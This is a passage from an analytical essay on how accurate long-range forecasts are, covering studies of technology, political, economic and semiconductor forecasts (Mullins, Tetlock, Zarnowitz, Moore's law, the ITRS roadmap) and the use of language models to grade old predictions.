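On a steady trend, timing errors grow at most in proportion to the horizon, so the success rate under this rule should stay level or rise as the horizon lengthens. The fall to 14 percent could instead come from changes in the trend's slope, or from more ambitious long-range forecasts, many of which never come true.

Fye and colleagues, like Albright, found that forecasts about computers did better than most. They found the same for robots and autonomous systems. They could not explain why from their data, and technology area was not a significant factor overall. That non-significant result is only weak evidence against an effect of type, because the 310 forecasts were divided among many areas, with few in each. None of the nine attributes records whether a quantity had been following a steady trend when the forecast was made. Maturity comes closest, but a mature technology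 may be improving steadily, standing still or approaching a limit.

A 2012 extension by Mullins enlarged the sample to 1,055 verified forecasts. New Space Economy reports that short-term forecasts and those based on numerical trends were again more accurate. The forecasts' attributes still could not predict which individual forecasts would succeed.

Mullins then applied the same scoring rule to forecasts of at least ten years and found that the horizon had no effect on accuracy. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Mullins could verify 435 of the 761 forecasts. About 34 percent succeeded at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond 20 years. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the longest group and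 the ten-year group runs from about 11 points lower to 18 points higher.

Because the rule's tolerance widens with the horizon, timing errors must still have grown. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21 percent of the time, assuming that an event could fall in any of the 59 years after the forecast. But that chance rises with the horizon, from about 10 percent for a ten-year forecast, which has a six-year window, to about 30 percent for a thirty-year forecast, which has an eighteen-year window. By Mullins's baseline, most of the forecasters' advantage over guessing disappears at the longest horizons. That baseline is doubtful, however, and Muehlhauser finds each study's baseline unconvincing.

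Mullins found larger differences between methods:

| Method | Forecasts | Successful | Average timing error if the event occurred | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% | 5.4 years | 3 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% | 7.3 years | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5.0 years | 5 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 6.7 years | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 10.1 years | 1 |

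Forecasts based on quantitative trends were significantly more accurate than those based on scenarios and expert opinion, but not significantly more accurate than those based on models or qualitative trends. Of two other methods, one had only seven forecasts and the other only eight.

Some of the report's conclusions are stronger than its tests support. Mullins concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess, but tested only whether each method was significantly worse than one. In the sample used for the test, expert forecasts succeeded 17 percent of the time, below the 21 percent baseline. The difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that experts did better than guessing.

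Mullins also reports that no regression model could predict accuracy, but the study accepted a model only if it explained at least 80 percent of the variation in error. That standard is unrealistic because random shocks cause much of the error even on a steady trend. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether method, horizon or type of change matters.

### Why the success rates differ so much

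| Study | Horizon | Rule for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 33 years | Average rating of 2 or lower | About 45%, and 80% in computing and communications |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 years | Demonstrated, on sale or in use by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 20 years | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to 10 years, then 14% |
| Mullins | 10 years or more | Event within 30% of the horizon | 33–36% |

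Kott and Perconti's 76 percent and Fye and colleagues' 14 percent measure different things. Suppose a forecaster in 1995 predicted a device for 2020 and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as true, but it would fail under the 30 percent rule because the device came 15 years early and the rule allows only seven and a half years on a 25-year forecast.

Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical tests, 36 percent met the 30 percent rule, while 56 percent predicted an event that had happened by the time of the study. The choice between these two definitions of success therefore changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

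The choice of documents may explain why the technology forecasts in Mullins's sample succeeded 37 percent of the time, while Fye and colleagues found a 14 percent success rate beyond ten years. The rule cannot explain this difference. Two NASA reports supplied 65 of the forecasts in Mullins's sample, and 34 of those succeeded. If all 65 count as technology forecasts, the other 63 technology forecasts in the sample succeeded only 21 percent of the time. The disagreement about long-range technology forecasts may therefore come largely from what NASA was forecasting, or from how the researchers read its reports.

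The two studies also had different results for experts. Fye and colleagues found that events predicted by experts were the most likely to occur. In Mullins's later sample, only about a third of the experts' events occurred, compared with two-thirds for quantitative trends. Nearly all of these expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, and some of its wording is hard to interpret. One forecast was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had already entered service in 1942.

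### Does method stand in for type of change?

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend only if they have past data on it. They may therefore use quantitative methods mainly for steady trends and consult experts about inventions that do not yet exist. If so, differences in accuracy between methods could partly reflect the type of change being forecast.

Suppose that forecasts of steady trends succeed 60 percent of the time and all other forecasts 20 percent of the time, regardless of method. If steady trends make up 80 percent of the quantitative forecasts and 20 percent of the expert ones, then 52 percent of the quantitative forecasts and 28 percent of the expert ones will succeed. A study that compared only methods would find a 24-point advantage for quantitative forecasting, although the method made no difference.

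Three of the documents in Mullins used quantitative trend analysis, with very different results. NASA's *Outlook for Space* succeeded in 19 of 28 forecasts, a UN study of urban and rural population in 17 of 40, and a UN study of agriculture in only 2 of 10. Without *Outlook for Space*, the success rate for quantitative trends falls from 48 to 37 percent, slightly below the rate for models. The method alone does not explain why NASA did so much better. The type of change may not explain it either, since nearly four-fifths of the forecasts in *Outlook for Space* needed a moderate amount of interpretation, the largest share for any document.

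To separate the effect of method from that of the type of change, an analyst would have to label each forecast by the trend at the time it was made and add that label to the regression alongside method and horizon. If quantitative methods lost most of their advantage when forecasts of steady trends were compared only with each other, that advantage had mostly reflected the type of change. If the advantage remained, the method itself would probably matter. The best data would be forecasts of the same quantity made in the same year by both extrapolation and expert judgment. Meng and colleagues compared forecasts of energy technologies in this way, and extrapolation usually beat the experts. Method therefore probably has some effect of its own, at least where a cost record exists.

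The same data could be used to test the interaction hypothesis. If the type of change affects how fast accuracy falls with the horizon, the drop beyond ten years should be smaller for quantities that were following steady trends. Fye and colleagues' published results are broken down by only one attribute at a time, so they don't show whether it is. But Muehlhauser notes that spreadsheets of all the forecasts and their scores accompany the 2012 extension, so someone could add the missing label for type of change to the existing data.

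The National Research Council committee warned that relying only on historical data gives too much weight to gradual change. Quantitative methods have this weakness even if they do better on average, and it would look unimportant in a sample with few paradigm shifts.

### How much old forecasts can teach

Muehlhauser concluded that past long-range forecasts are difficult to learn much of value from. One reason is imprecise wording. In 1964, forecasters predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The forecast could be true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody kept the right records.

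Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge: being right 50 percent of the time is poor for someone who claimed to be 90 percent sure, but may be good for someone who claimed 50 percent. Most cases also lack a simple baseline to show how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, that few studies can show what caused a difference in accuracy, and that old exercises may not resemble the decisions people face now.

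Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study but advises against drawing major conclusions from it, partly because the study treats every forecast as a prediction of when something will first happen. This can give odd results for quantities that change slowly. For example, a forecast that a country will have 50 million people in 2000 would fail if its population peaked at 49.9 million, an error of only 0.2 percent.

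Only some of these problems affect a comparison between types of change. An analyst can compare success rates in two fields without knowing the forecasters' probabilities, and weak incentives would probably affect both fields. Not knowing how difficult the forecasts were is a more serious problem. Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts may have succeeded because they were easier than those in other fields, and comparing success rates cannot rule that out.

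Kott and Perconti argue that long-range forecasts can be accurate enough to guide research spending. By their count, 89 percent of the military statements pointed to areas where research had made significant progress and was still active. This is a much easier test than whether the technology arrived, and it would give little help to a manager choosing between two active areas. They also cite a 1981 study of mental health care in which 13 of 18 predictions were right after thirty years. Coin flips would get at least 13 right about 5 percent of the time.

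A former prediction-market trader replying to Muehlhauser's article argued that the general question has no answer because predictability depends on what is being forecast. The Sun will almost certainly exist in ten years, but nobody can predict a coin flip. This is a fair objection to quoting one success rate for all long-range forecasts. However, technology forecasters often don't know in advance whether what they are forecasting is predictable, whereas everyone knows this about the Sun and a coin flip.

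A forecaster can be right about a trend, such as steady progress in computing, and still be wrong about the products it will make possible. The programmer Dan Luu scored the predictions of well-known futurists and gave 3 percent to the physicist Michio Kaku, who relied heavily on exponential progress in computers and biotechnology. The scores are one critic's judgement.

### Scoring with language models

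People are now using language models to score old forecasts, which could make larger samples feasible. Feedbagel's *Using LLMs to Retrospectively Analyze and Grade Decade-Old Hacker News Predictions*, a summary of a blog post, describes a proposal to grade ten-year-old discussions on a technology forum for foresight. In *Anyone can make a prediction*, the futurist Jim Carroll reports that he had Claude, Anthropic's language model, extract and grade forecasts from thousands of his own posts.

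Carroll's exercise is not an independent test, since he chose the procedure and has an interest in the result. He also puts forecasts that got the direction right but were too early in a separate category, and the 30 percent rule might count these as failures. A more useful study would use a model to apply several fixed rules to the same forecasts, with people checking a random sample of the grades. More forecasts can be scored as their target years arrive. *2025*, a 1997 book of scenarios based on a three-year project for 18 large organisations, has now reached its target year. The clients had asked for a "best shot" at describing that year, according to *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), an article by one of the book's authors.

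Language models might also supply the missing measure of difficulty, by forecasting the same events from material available when the original forecasts were made. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems can search for articles only up to a cutoff date. The researchers also separately reviewed the dates of the retrieved material, which cost about $1,200 in total. To check how consistent this review was, they repeated it on 3,087 pages retrieved for 100 questions.

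Filtering the pages does not remove what a model learned in training. A current model asked to judge Kahn and Wiener's list as if it were 1967 has already learned that the internet was developed and human hibernation was not. Its difficulty estimates and trend labels could therefore reintroduce the hindsight that labelling as of the forecast date is meant to prevent.

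## Evidence from forecasts outside technology

Forecasters in politics and economics have often stated probabilities or predicted one quantity for several dates at once. These forecasts are much less vague than old technology forecasts, and analysts can directly compare their accuracy at different horizons. But the result depends on which forecasts they compare.

### One question over time, or many questions of different length

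An analyst can follow a single question as its date approaches to see whether forecasts improve, or compare short-horizon questions with long-horizon ones to see whether the distant future is harder to predict. The four invented forecasts in the table show how these comparisons can give opposite results. Both events happen.

| Question | Time before the outcome | Forecast | Brier score | Score minus the question's average |
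|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the governing party win the election? | 2 months | 50% | 0.25 | +0.08 |
| Will the governing party win the election? | 1 month | 70% | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| Will the city still have a million people? | 4 years | 80% | 0.04 | +0.015 |
| Will the city still have a million people? | 2 years | 90% | 0.01 | −0.015 |

On each question, the later forecast, which has the shorter horizon, is more accurate. But the four-year question about a city's population has an average score of 0.025, much better than the 0.17 for the two-month question about an election. Pooling all four forecasts makes longer horizons look easier, because the two worst scores come from the two shortest horizons. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises here because a city's population changes slowly, while the likely winner of an election can change in a few weeks.

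The last column corrects for difficulty by subtracting each question's average score, and earlier forecasts are still worse. But any extra difficulty of long-running questions would be included in their averages, so the subtraction would remove it too. The correction can therefore show whether forecasts improve as a date approaches, but not whether distant dates are harder to forecast.

### Forecasts on two public websites

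Metaculus and PredictionBook are websites where people, mostly hobbyists, assign probabilities to future events. Each provides about 45,000 data points on yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The longest horizon is just over ten years on PredictionBook and nearly four on Metaculus, but the typical horizon is only a couple of months.

On a single question, forecasts on both sites tended to improve as the date approached. The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Fitting a straight line to each question and averaging the lines implies Brier scores above 1 at horizons of more than a year, which is impossible. PredictionBook has only about three forecasts per question, and its results made sense only after questions with fewer than ten were excluded. Subtracting each question's average score also makes earlier forecasts look worse on both sites, by a statistically significant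 but very small amount.

When different questions are compared, however, PredictionBook forecasts were slightly better on questions that ran longer, with the Brier score falling by about 0.007 for each extra year. On Metaculus, how long a question ran had no detectable effect. If there were no true effect, chance would produce a slope at least as large as the one measured about 80 percent of the time.

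Across all forecasts, the correlation between horizon and Brier score is about 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook, so horizon explains about 0.04 percent of the variation in scores on either platform. An earlier calculation for Metaculus gave about −0.2, but it grouped the data by horizon and correlated the group averages, which discarded most of the variation.

The next table breaks down the PredictionBook scores by horizon. The "expected" score is what the same probabilities would have scored if events had happened exactly as often as forecasters said. For example, someone who always says 90 percent and is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.09.

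| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

Scores improve at long horizons, but the difference in the last column hardly changes. Nearly all of the improvement comes from forecasters justifiably giving probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent. The mix of frequent and occasional forecasters was similar at every horizon, so a more skilled group does not seem to explain the improvement.

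The most likely explanation is that people choose easier questions when they ask about the distant future. They ask what populations and the climate will be like in several decades, but ask about markets and elections only a month ahead. Some systems also become more predictable with time. A double pendulum swings chaotically, so its position a second from now can be harder to predict than its position in an hour, when it will be hanging still.

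However, events on both sites happened less often than forecasters expected, and the gap widened with the horizon. This may be because forecasters judge whether an event sounds plausible and neglect how rarely such events happen by a given date. A correction fitted to half of the PredictionBook data would lower a 60 percent forecast to 55 percent at horizons under a year and to 41 percent beyond five years. These exact figures are unreliable, because the corrected long-range forecasts were still poorly calibrated on the other half of the data.

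The Metaculus sample contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests. Its roughly 48,000 data points are successive values of the community prediction, rather than individual forecasts. The community prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and one new forecast barely changes it. The points come from 557 questions, or about 86 per question. If the errors of two points on the same question had a correlation of 0.9, those 86 points would be worth about 1.1 independent ones by the formula for overlapping data, and the whole set would be worth about 620. Questions that attracted more forecasts also count for more, up to a cap of 101 points each. A later analysis of the full data, with nearly twice as many questions, largely reproduced the results.

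Data from Metaculus and PredictionBook cannot establish how far ahead forecasting is possible. One type of curve fitted to the pooled scores implies that forecasts become almost useless after about 3.6 years on Metaculus and 18 years on PredictionBook. Another type fits almost as well but implies limits of 75 days on Metaculus and less than a day on PredictionBook. The pooled scores also combine subjects of very different difficulty, including AI, where Metaculus reports that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines.

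### Nuclear weapons and national borders

A study has to ask the same questions at every horizon to avoid selecting easier ones for the long range. Tetlock and colleagues had such data from a side project to Tetlock's research on expert political judgment. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters gave the probability that each country on a list would openly become a nuclear power, proven by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The last outcomes became known in 2022.

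The design is close to the matched panel described earlier, because the 1997 group forecast both subjects for the same dates. Both subjects concern rare events, rather than steady trends, in systems that usually change slowly. Tetlock and colleagues chose them to give long-range forecasters a fair chance, and left out countries such as Iceland, whose nuclear future was too easy to predict.

The next table gives the average Brier scores. The "constant forecast" assigns each event a probability equal to the share of events that happened by that date, which nobody could have known in advance.

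| Horizon | Proliferation: events | Forecasters | Constant forecast | Borders: events | Forecasters | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 10% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 12% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.17 |

In regressions, the Brier score, a measure of forecast error, rose with the horizon by about 0.002 a year for proliferation and 0.005 a year for borders. Over 25 years, that adds 0.05 to the score for proliferation and 0.125 for borders. Both regression lines start at about 0.03, so the gap between the subjects comes almost entirely from error growing faster for borders, as the interaction hypothesis predicts.

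The estimate of the difference in growth is imprecise. Each slope has a standard error of about 0.001, so the difference of 0.003 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.000 to 0.006 if the two estimates are independent. They are not independent, because the same people answered both sets of questions and the same events count at several horizons.

Expertise helped on only one of the subjects, nuclear proliferation. At 25 years, proliferation experts scored 0.05 and other forecasters scored 0.08. The experts gave an average probability of 72 percent to the cases in which a country did go nuclear and 9 percent to the rest, while the other forecasters gave 52 and 13 percent. On borders, specialists and non-specialists both scored 0.15.

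### Does a higher Brier score mean less knowledge?

Part of the increase in error would have occurred even if the forecasters had known as much about the distant future as about the near future. Suppose a country has a 0.5 percent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons each year, and a forecaster knows this. The correct probability is 2.5 percent over five years and 11.8 percent over 25. The expected Brier score of these correct probabilities still rises from 0.024 to 0.104, because the outcome becomes less certain.

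This does not explain the difference between the subjects, because the constant forecast's score rose by 0.08 between the five-year and 25-year horizons in both. The forecasters' score rose by 0.04 for proliferation and 0.09 for borders, so their advantage over the constant forecast grew for proliferation and shrank slightly for borders.

A better test is whether forecasters could still tell likely cases from unlikely ones. The area under the curve (AUC) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than one that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to three commentaries on the study, reports that the AUC of proliferation experts fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while that of other forecasters fell from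 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Even the 25-year proliferation forecasts therefore separated likely from unlikely cases better than the five-year border forecasts did, which is hard to reconcile with the horizon-only hypothesis.

### Few forecasters, few events and a coarse scale

The 1988 group had 13 forecasters, including four proliferation experts. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 proliferation experts and nine border specialists. They spent about a minute on each country.

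The small number of events is a more serious limitation. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. They count as five positive outcomes out of 42 because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists. Pakistan, which tested in 1998, is the only positive case at the five-year horizon, so the experts' near-perfect AUC at that horizon depends on one country. Nine of the 40 border questions had positive outcomes, but Ethiopia was involved in three of those nine, and Russia and Serbia in two each. If one conflict had gone differently, several outcomes might have changed.

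The probability scale ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the instructions told forecasters to round any probability below 0.05 to zero. As a result, 65 percent of all answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier score, since rounding a correct 4 percent to zero adds only 0.0016 on average, but it makes it harder to see how forecasters extended their judgments over time. For example, a steady risk of 4 percent every five years adds up to 18 percent over 25 years, so a forecaster who assumed that risk would have to answer zero for the first five years and 0.2 for the full 25.

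When forecasters did give a five-year probability of 0.1 or more, most raised it too little for the longer periods. If the risk stays constant, a 10 percent chance in five years becomes 41 percent in 25:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ = 0.41

Proliferation experts came closest to this rule. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people stay anchored to their first estimate, though a forecaster might also have expected the risk to fall. If anchoring is the explanation, some long-range error comes from faulty arithmetic rather than unpredictable events.

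### How sceptics and meliorists read the result

Tetlock and colleagues contrast two schools of thought on long-range political forecasting. Radical sceptics consider it futile because small accidents change the course of history. Moderate "meliorists" expect some subjects, but not others, to remain predictable for decades.

Meliorists can point out that proliferation experts beat both well-educated generalists and the constant forecast at 25 years. They kept this advantage when the researchers counted only the three countries that went nuclear as hard cases. Sceptics can reply that expertise made no difference on borders, and that the good results come from, in the researchers' own words, "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

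Sceptics can also argue that the experts were lucky. The experts gave Iran an average probability of 52 percent of going nuclear within 25 years, the highest for any country that did not do so. Counting Iran as a nuclear power would have slightly increased their advantage. But on a separate question, the experts thought nuclear war less likely than other forecasters did, so a war before 2022 would have made them look worse.

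Tetlock and colleagues propose that sceptics and meliorists state numerical predictions before the next study. A sceptic might predict that expertise has an effect of zero beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A meliorist might predict 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The observed effect for proliferation was 0.40, which is four standard deviations from the sceptic's prediction and 1.3 from the meliorist's. The effect for borders was close to zero, as the sceptic would expect. These example predictions came after the results, so they show how such a test would work but cannot settle the dispute.

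The commentaries offer reasons why the subjects differed. In *What is predictable*, Treisman (2024) proposes "causal regularity", or how consistently the same causes lead to the same outcome. According to Tetlock and colleagues, he argues that expertise helps most when regularity is intermediate, because everyone can predict a very regular process and nobody can predict a very irregular one. A country needs a fairly well-defined set of capabilities and motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Treisman also gives the effect of economic development on democracy as an example of something that is easier to forecast over the long range than the short range.

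In *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, Poast (2023) suggests that nuclear proliferation is so technical that a well-informed outsider will almost certainly miss something important. This explains the experts' advantage better than the effect of the horizon, because non-experts also found proliferation easier than borders, and their accuracy on it declined more slowly as the horizon lengthened.

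The third commentator, Solingen, suspects that generalists reasoned too much from the theory that insecure states will seek their own weapons. The average forecasts partly support her suspicion. Generalists gave Saudi Arabia 14 percent and Taiwan 7 percent, while experts gave them 6 and 1 percent. But the experts were slightly more worried than the generalists about Iran and Germany, which are also risks according to the theory.

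Causal regularity is close to "type of change" as used in the type-only and interaction hypotheses, but Treisman applied it to proliferation and borders after the results were known, so the circularity problem applies here too. The study also compares only two subjects, which differ in many ways.

Tetlock and colleagues also extend the error curves beyond the data. They project that border forecasts would become no better than always saying 50 percent just after 50 years, while proliferation experts would still do better than that after 100 years. The curves are based on three horizons, and always saying 50 percent is a poor strategy for rare events, so the projection is weak evidence about whether century-long forecasts would be useful.

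### Turning points in the economy

In the proliferation and border questions, the event became more likely as the period grew longer. Economic downturns can become less likely over a longer period. Zarnowitz (1967), in *Time Span of Forecasts and Predictive Accuracy*, studied five sets of US forecasts of national output and industrial production between 1947 and 1963, with horizons of three to 18 months.

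The average size of the errors grew with the horizon. In one set of forecasts, the average error in the predicted change in gross national product rose from $5.0 billion at three months to $12.2 billion at twelve months. The error grew 2.4-fold while the horizon quadrupled, which gives a slope of 0.64 in a regression of log error on log horizon. Accumulating shocks would give a slope of 0.5, and a misjudged growth rate would give a slope of 1.

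That slope depends on when the horizon is taken to start. Economic data arrive late, so forecasters also had to estimate the recent past. Zarnowitz allows for this by adding three months to each horizon. The same errors then grow 2.4-fold as the horizon grows 2.5-fold, so the slope is almost 1. This fits his suggestion that many forecasters simply projected a growth rate forward.

Forecasts got the direction of change wrong less often at longer horizons. Zarnowitz calls it a turning-point error when a forecast predicts a rise and output falls, or the reverse. In four of the sets combined, the share of these errors in forecasts of gross national product fell from about 24 percent at three and six months to 10 percent at nine to 15 months. For industrial production, it fell from 26 to 13 percent.

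The forecasters had not become better at predicting recessions. Output had usually recovered by the end of a longer period, so there were fewer net declines, and forecasters predicted fewer declines. Gross national product fell in 11 of the 71 shorter forecast periods but in only two of the 73 longer ones. Someone who always predicted growth would have been wrong 15 percent of the time at short horizons and 3 percent at long ones, beating the forecasters at both. When Zarnowitz looked at individual quarters or half-years, he found no significant ability to predict a turning point several months ahead, even after allowing for errors in the date.

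He also split each long forecast into the changes it implied for successive quarters. Overall, the error in these changes did not grow steadily from one quarter to the next. In one set of forecasts, however, the error rose from $4.6 billion in the first quarter to $9.5 billion in the fourth during periods that contained a turning point, and fell from $5.2 billion to $3.6 billion in other periods. A downturn can begin at any time, so the later quarters of a forecast are more likely to come after it has begun.

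The pattern resembles what the interaction hypothesis predicts, but it comes from only nine forecasts. The comparison is also circular, because Zarnowitz sorted the periods by what had happened in them.

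## Forecasts of computer hardware

Albright's reviewers rated most computing forecasts as correct, but some measures of hardware have improved for much longer than others. Chip makers have kept fitting more transistors onto each chip for sixty years. Processor clock speeds rose just as fast until about 2004 and have barely changed since. One industry committee forecast both chip density and clock speed for the same dates, so hardware provides a real example of the matched design.

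### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that by 1975 the chip with the lowest cost per component would hold 65,000 components. At the time it held about 50, and he assumed the number would keep doubling every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had drawn a line through five points, for 1959 to 1964.

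The actual count was about half of Moore's forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, which reports nine doublings over the decade instead of ten. That is a log error of −0.69 and a timing error of one year. With the volatility Farmer and Lafond list for transistor costs, their formula would give a typical log error of about 1.3 for a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes, so Moore did better than a trend forecaster should expect.

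The measured accuracy of Moore's 1965 forecast depends on which chip is used to test it. In the speech *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) tracked the most complex chips on the market, not the cheapest per component, and found that complexity had kept doubling every year. His latest example was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. If each bit is counted as one component, his 1965 forecast was too high by a factor of four.

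Moore also predicted that the doubling would slow down. Chip complexity had risen about 65,000-fold between 1959 and 1975. He attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips, a factor of 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to circuit designs that wasted less space. He expected the first two trends to continue, but circuits were now packed so tightly that better design could contribute only another factor of four.

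The first two factors multiply to 640 over 16 years, or one doubling every 1.7 years. If the last factor of four had been spread over the five years to 1980, growth would have stayed close to the old annual doubling until then and slowed afterwards. Moore similarly forecast a doubling every two years "by the end of the decade", with several million components on a chip by about 1985.

Memory chips with a million bits reached the market around 1985. Each bit needed a transistor and a capacitor, so the chips had just over two million components. If the forecast of "several million" means three million, its log error is −0.36. Annual doubling would have given 67 million, about 30 times the actual number. Processors had far fewer components than memory chips, with 275,000 transistors in Intel's 386 of 1985.

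Mollick (2006) argues that the praise for Moore's law doesn't match its actual performance, and notes that Moore revised the rate after only ten years. That criticism is fair for the 1965 version, which would have failed badly by 1985. The revised rate, a doubling every two years, has lasted much longer. Starting from the 2,300 transistors in Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, it gives about 174 billion by early 2024, when Nvidia announced its B200 processor with 208 billion. But starting from Moore's 65,000 components in 1975, it gives 1.5 trillion, which is seven times too high, and it reaches the B200's count about six years too early. The B200's count also covers two large chips joined in one package.

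Moore's 1975 forecast shows that a forecast can be accurate even when the slope of the trend changes. Moore could anticipate the change because he knew what had produced the growth and which source of it was running out. A forecaster with just the component counts would have seen only 16 years of steady doubling.

### The same committee, two quantities

In the 1990s the chip industry began to publish joint forecasts, which became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a set of slides by the chair of the roadmap's design group, reports that more than 800 people contributed to the 2001 edition. The roadmap covered 15 years and included two quantities that can usefully be compared.

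The half-pitch of a memory chip is half the distance from one wire to the next. Halving it quadruples the number of components that fit in a given area. A processor's clock frequency is the number of cycles it completes each second. Before 2001, finer lines had doubled component density about every two years, and clock frequency had doubled at about the same rate.

The table compares the 2001 forecasts with the actual values. The actual half-pitches are approximate and come partly from later roadmaps. For example, slides by Allan (2010) on the 2009 edition still give 45 nanometres (nm) for 2010, the same figure as the 2001 forecast. The actual clock speeds are those of the fastest commercial processors, which from 2007 onwards were IBM's server and mainframe chips. Using ordinary desktop processors, which were slower, would make the clock speed errors larger.

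| Year | Horizon | Half-pitch, forecast / actual | Log error in density | Clock, forecast / actual | Log error in clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3 years | 90 / 90 nm | 0.00 | 4.0 / 3.8 GHz | −0.05 |
| 2007 | 6 years | 65 / 65 nm | 0.00 | 6.7 / 4.7 GHz | −0.36 |
| 2010 | 9 years | 45 / 45 nm | 0.00 | 11.5 / 5.2 GHz | −0.79 |
| 2013 | 12 years | 32 / 28 nm | 0.27 | 19.3 / 5.5 GHz | −1.26 |
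| 2016 | 15 years | 22 / 20 nm | 0.19 | 28.8 / 5.0 GHz | −1.75 |

At three years the two forecasts were about equally accurate. At fifteen years the density forecast was within about 20 percent, while the clock speed forecast was too high by a factor of almost six. The committee had expected similar growth in both, about 0.24 a year for the log of density and 0.19 for the log of clock speed, so the difference in accuracy is not due to one forecast assuming much faster growth.

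The errors in the clock-speed forecasts grow by about 0.15 a year after 2007. Extending that line backwards gives an error of zero in late 2004. In October of that year, Intel cancelled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 and turned to multi-core processors. A single change in slope a few years after the forecast origin would produce this pattern.

The zeros in the density column overstate the committee's accuracy, because the industry rounded half-pitches to a few named generations. Processor data show a larger error. The 2001 roadmap forecast that high-performance processors would have 8.8 billion transistors in 2016, and a large Intel server chip of that year had 7.2 billion, a log error of only −0.21. But the committee had assumed a chip of 310 square millimetres, and Intel's measured about 456, so the log error in transistors per square millimetre was −0.59, still only a third of the clock error.

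### Was feature size really a steady trend?

The trend in half-pitch also changed slope. Half-pitch had been shrinking by 30 percent every two years, but after 2001 the same reduction took about three years. Someone who extended the two-year cycle from 130 nm in 2001 would have forecast just under 10 nm for 2016, which was half the actual figure, and a density four times too high. The committee avoided this error because it had forecast the slower cycle.

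The roadmap had forecast the same slowdown before, but too early. *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, the tables from the roadmap's 2000 update, reprints the 1999 forecasts, which put 130 nm technology in 2002 and 100 nm in 2005. Semiconductor Digest reported that the industry reached 130 nm a year early and expected to reach 100 nm two years early. Kahng's slides say that the three-year cycle should return after 2001, but add "but….so we have said before". The 2001 density forecasts may therefore have succeeded partly by luck.

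Simple extrapolation would have done much worse on clock speed. Doubling every two years from 1.7 GHz in 2001 gives about 300 GHz in 2016, a log error of −4.1, compared with −1.5 for density. Density and clock speed were growing at the same rate at the forecast origin, and both later slowed, but clock speed slowed far more. The difference between the two forecasts therefore comes partly from the size of the break, and only partly from one trend being steady and the other broken.

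The roadmap was also a plan, meant to tell suppliers what equipment and materials chip makers would need. Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" among its tensions. If hundreds of companies invest to meet a forecast date, the forecast is more likely to come true. This probably made half-pitch more predictable than a quantity that companies did not coordinate on. But the clock forecast was also a target in the roadmap, and it was still wrong.

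Forecasts of new manufacturing methods were less accurate than forecasts of the trend those methods were supposed to sustain. In 2001 the committee expected conventional optical lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light, to reach its limit at the 65 nm generation. It expected the 45 nm generation, in about 2010, to need a new method such as extreme ultraviolet lithography. Chip makers instead extended the old method by placing water between the lens and the silicon and by printing some layers in several steps. Extreme ultraviolet lithography entered volume production only in 2019, about nine years late. The 1999 tables also show factories using silicon wafers 450 millimetres across in 2014, but no factory uses them in volume today.

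### Why clock speed stalled

A processor turns electrical power into heat. Most of the power in the processors of the 1990s went into switching transistors on and off, and for a given activity it follows

power per transistor ∝ C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance the transistor has to charge, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency.

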